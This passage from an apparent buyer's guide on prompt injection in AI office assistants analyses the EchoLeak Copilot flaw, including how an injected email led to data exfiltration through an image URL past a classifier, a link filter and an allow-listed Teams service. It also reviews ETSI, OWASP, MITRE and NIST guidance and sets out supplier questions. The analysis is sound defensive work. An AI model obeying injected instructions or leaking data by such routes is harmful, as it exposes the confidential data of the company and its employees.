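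Data can still leave by other routes. A colleague's mailbox might forward everything to a private account, or an answer shown to the employee might include an image from an outsider's server, and the request for that image can carry data out.

### EchoLeak: three safeguards that failed and one that was missing

EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract company data through an image. Copilot could read an employee's mail and files but couldn't send email by itself, so a ban on outgoing mail would not have prevented the leak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public accounts but did not reproduce it. An outsider sent the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, it retrieved that email along with company material and followed the instructions, placing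 confidential details in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the details outside the company without the employee clicking anything.

Microsoft had safeguards at three points:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The email read like an ordinary business request to a person, and the classifier let it through.
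- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised one way of writing a link, but the attack used another.
- A content security policy, which lists the addresses from which a browser may load material, blocked images from unknown servers. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and the attack went through that service.

The classifier failed, as the first row of the table suggests it would, because nothing in the email's wording marked it as an attack. Links in an answer, however, follow a formal grammar, so the fix for SQL injection and similar vulnerabilities does carry over to link filtering. Software can parse the whole answer and display only the elements on a short allow-list, however the model writes them. Microsoft's link filter apparently matched a pattern instead.

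The content security policy was a deterministic control, but it consistently allowed a request it should have blocked. The Teams service was itself a confused deputy, because the policy let the browser contact it and it would then act on an address supplied by anyone. Anyone assessing an allow-list therefore needs to know what an outsider could get each listed destination to do.

Copilot had no limit on what it could read together. Reddy and Gujral argue that if Copilot never used mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, EchoLeak "fails by design". The confused deputy comparison leads directly to that rule, because the sender had no right to read the company's files but Copilot did. The comparison with Spectre leads to the same rule through the principle of keeping hostile text and secrets apart. Neither comparison depends on recognising the email as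 an attack.

Such a rule makes Copilot less useful. An employee who asks how a project is going would get an answer that ignores the client's latest email. Reddy and Gujral would let the employee explicitly ask to include outside mail, but each such request brings back the dangerous combination.

The paper also rates eight defences against each step of the attack, but a buyer should give these ratings little weight. It calls them theoretical in one place and test results in another, although it includes no experiments. It also rates the rule on outside mail as failing against the final leak, which contradicts its claim that the rule would defeat the attack. That claim is right if software applies the rule before retrieval, because an email that never reaches the model can't affect its answer.

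Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. EchoLeak therefore shows that an attack could defeat several safeguards in a widely used product, but not that it harmed any customer. Customers couldn't have repaired the classifier or the link filter themselves, which is a good reason to make the supplier answerable for safeguards inside its product.

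### What the standards and guidance assume

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) mentions indirect prompt injection once, in the introduction, and its provisions are general enough to fit all five comparisons. ETSI, a European standards body, published it in April 2025 as a technical specification (TS 104 223) and in December as a European standard (EN 304 223). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

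| Provision | Requirement, in brief | Comparison it fits | What it leaves open for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1-2 | All staff keep up with AI security threats | Phishing | What staff can do about text they can't see |
| 5.1.2-2 | Systems withstand adversarial attacks | Memory corruption | Which attacks, and how often |
| 5.1.2-6 | Systems get only the permissions their functions require | Confused deputy | Whether permissions fall after the assistant reads a stranger's mail |
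| 5.2.1-4.1 | Developers and operators check and sanitise data and inputs | SQL injection | What to remove from a polite request |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Independent testers should examine security | Side channels | How many attempts they get, and whether they adapt |

Provision 5.1.2-6 is the most useful of these, but the office assistant could meet it and still leak the addresses. The assistant needs permission both to look up records and to send mail. The danger comes from using the two together after reading a stranger's message, which a list of permissions drawn up at installation doesn't show. David C presents the NCSC advice as aligned with TS 104 223, but the rule that privileges should drop to those of the text's author appears in the NCSC post, not in the standard.

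ETSI's standard warns that a higher level of risk will persist in AI systems despite controls. Developers who can't resolve a threat must tell the organisation running the system, which must then tell its users. That gives a buyer grounds to demand a written list of unresolved threats. But telling users about a threat does little to control it, since an employee who knew about EchoLeak still couldn't have stopped an image from loading.

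OWASP's wording has moved towards the confused deputy comparison. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* expresses doubt that any prevention is foolproof, but the first mitigation it lists is to constrain the model through the system prompt, including an instruction to ignore attempts to change its core instructions. SC Media, a trade publication, went further and called the system prompt the "first and most effective control point". This advice treats the model like an employee who follows written rules, but in He and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 remained vulnerable to injected commands even with a safety prompt.

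Coker reports that OWASP, in the August 2026 edition of its list, advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. A limit on what outputs may reach would have applied to EchoLeak's image. Respan, a software vendor, reports that OWASP also acknowledges in the new entry that there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query. "Excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy, rose from sixth place to third.

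Prompt injection's first place on the OWASP list is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often attacks succeed. Coker reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight it hard, so few clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but public databases would also show few exploits if attackers had easier options.

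OWASP (2025) also publishes a separate list for agents. LatticeFlow AI, which has turned that list into 41 controls, describes the first risk, Agent Goal Hijack, as the manipulation of an agent's objectives, task selection or "decision pathways". The name fits an attack that produces a resignation letter nobody asked for, but it fits one that produces a false contact address less well, because the assistant is still pursuing the employee's goal. A supplier that only checks whether the agent has stayed on its task could miss the false address.

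The clearest statement of the injection view is MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. MITRE files the entry, titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", under command injection. It rates sanitising input to remove "misleading or dangerous characters" as highly effective, but this would leave the training-day message unchanged. MITRE gives only a moderate rating to building prompts that distinguish the developer's text from the user's.

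Sanitising works in one of MITRE's own examples, a chatbot that explains the difference between two catalogue entries. An attacker adds a request for a pirate poem to one of the entry numbers, and the fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits. An email assistant can't use such a strict allow-list because it has to accept messages written in ordinary language. In a second example, a system prompt contains a secret token, and the suggested fix is to tell the model not to reveal it. MITRE adds that a developer could instead keep the token out of the prompt, which is much better because the model then has no token to leak.

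MITRE also notes that the root cause may be a weakness other than CWE-1427 when a prompt draws on third-party sources that the developer should not have trusted, as can happen with indirect injection. A report that a product is free of CWE-1427 may therefore not cover attacks through incoming mail.

The category assigned to a vulnerability can also lead engineers to the wrong fix. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 vulnerabilities. One, from August 2026, is a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that let an injection bypass the consent gate on a tool for running shell commands. The category draws attention to the text that reached the model, but it is more urgent to find out why anything the model read could get past the gate.

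SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US agency NIST, accommodates both views. Reddy and Gujral match the arrival of the EchoLeak email to the catalogue's controls on input validation, Copilot's retrieval of the email to least privilege, and the outgoing link to the control of information flows. A supplier that had worked only on input validation could truthfully claim to follow the catalogue. ETSI lists NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning among the references for its provisions on threats, but the provisions' examples of attacks are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, not prompt injection.

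### One requirement written two ways

A buyer who thinks of prompt injection as SQL injection might put this in the contract:

> The supplier shall sanitise all incoming email to remove malicious instructions before the assistant processes it.

Nobody can verify that the supplier has met this requirement, because nobody can list all the instructions it covers. After a leak, the supplier could also point to thousands of blocked messages and argue that it had complied.

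Written for a confused deputy, the requirement might read:

Once the assistant has read text from outside the company, software outside the model must block all employee record lookups, outgoing messages and requests to outside servers, unless the employee approves the action after seeing its actual destination and contents. This restriction must last until the assistant restarts with an empty context, and must apply again whenever the assistant reads text it saved while restricted.

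A tester can check this version without fooling the model. The tester replaces the model with a short script that requests each forbidden action and sees whether the software blocks it. If the script can't send the addresses, a deceived model making the same calls can't either. The tester still has to look for routes the script misses, as it would have missed the Teams service.

The second version is less convenient because the assistant needs approval for every reply after it reads the morning's mail. A tired or deceived employee may also approve the message with the addresses. The company could remove the exception for home addresses, so that the assistant could not send them outside even with approval.

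### Questions for a supplier who says a product stops prompt injection

| Question | Answers that should count against the supplier |
|---|---|
| Which attacks does the product stop, and what counts as a success for the attacker? | "All of them", or figures for jailbreaks |
| Who wrote the test attacks, how many attempts did they have, and did they know the defence? | A public list of old attacks, or a percentage without the number of attempts |
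| If the model obeys an attacker completely, what harm can it still do? | "That can't happen", or a description of the detector |
| May our tester replace the model with a script that requests forbidden actions? | A refusal, or an admission that a second model decides which actions to allow |
| By what routes can information leave? | A list that names email but omits links, images and saved files, or an allow-list whose destinations nobody has examined |
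| Whose permissions does the assistant have after it reads a stranger's email? | "The employee's", with no further restriction |
| With these safeguards on, how many of our ordinary tasks does it finish, and how often does it ask for approval? | Security results from one configuration and usability results from another |
| Which threats have you been unable to resolve? | "None" |
| What do you test again when the model or a tool changes? | A certificate for an earlier version |
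| After a successful attack, what would the logs show? | Only the assistant's own account of what it did |

Some of these answers matter more than others. If the supplier can't describe its test attacks, the buyer can ignore the percentage and judge the product on its other controls. But if the supplier can't say what a fully misled model could do, the buyer can't estimate the worst loss and shouldn't connect the assistant to employee records. A good answer to that question will sound less impressive than the sales claim. For example, it might be that an attacker could distort a summary or leave an unwanted draft in the employee's folder, but could not send anything outside the company.
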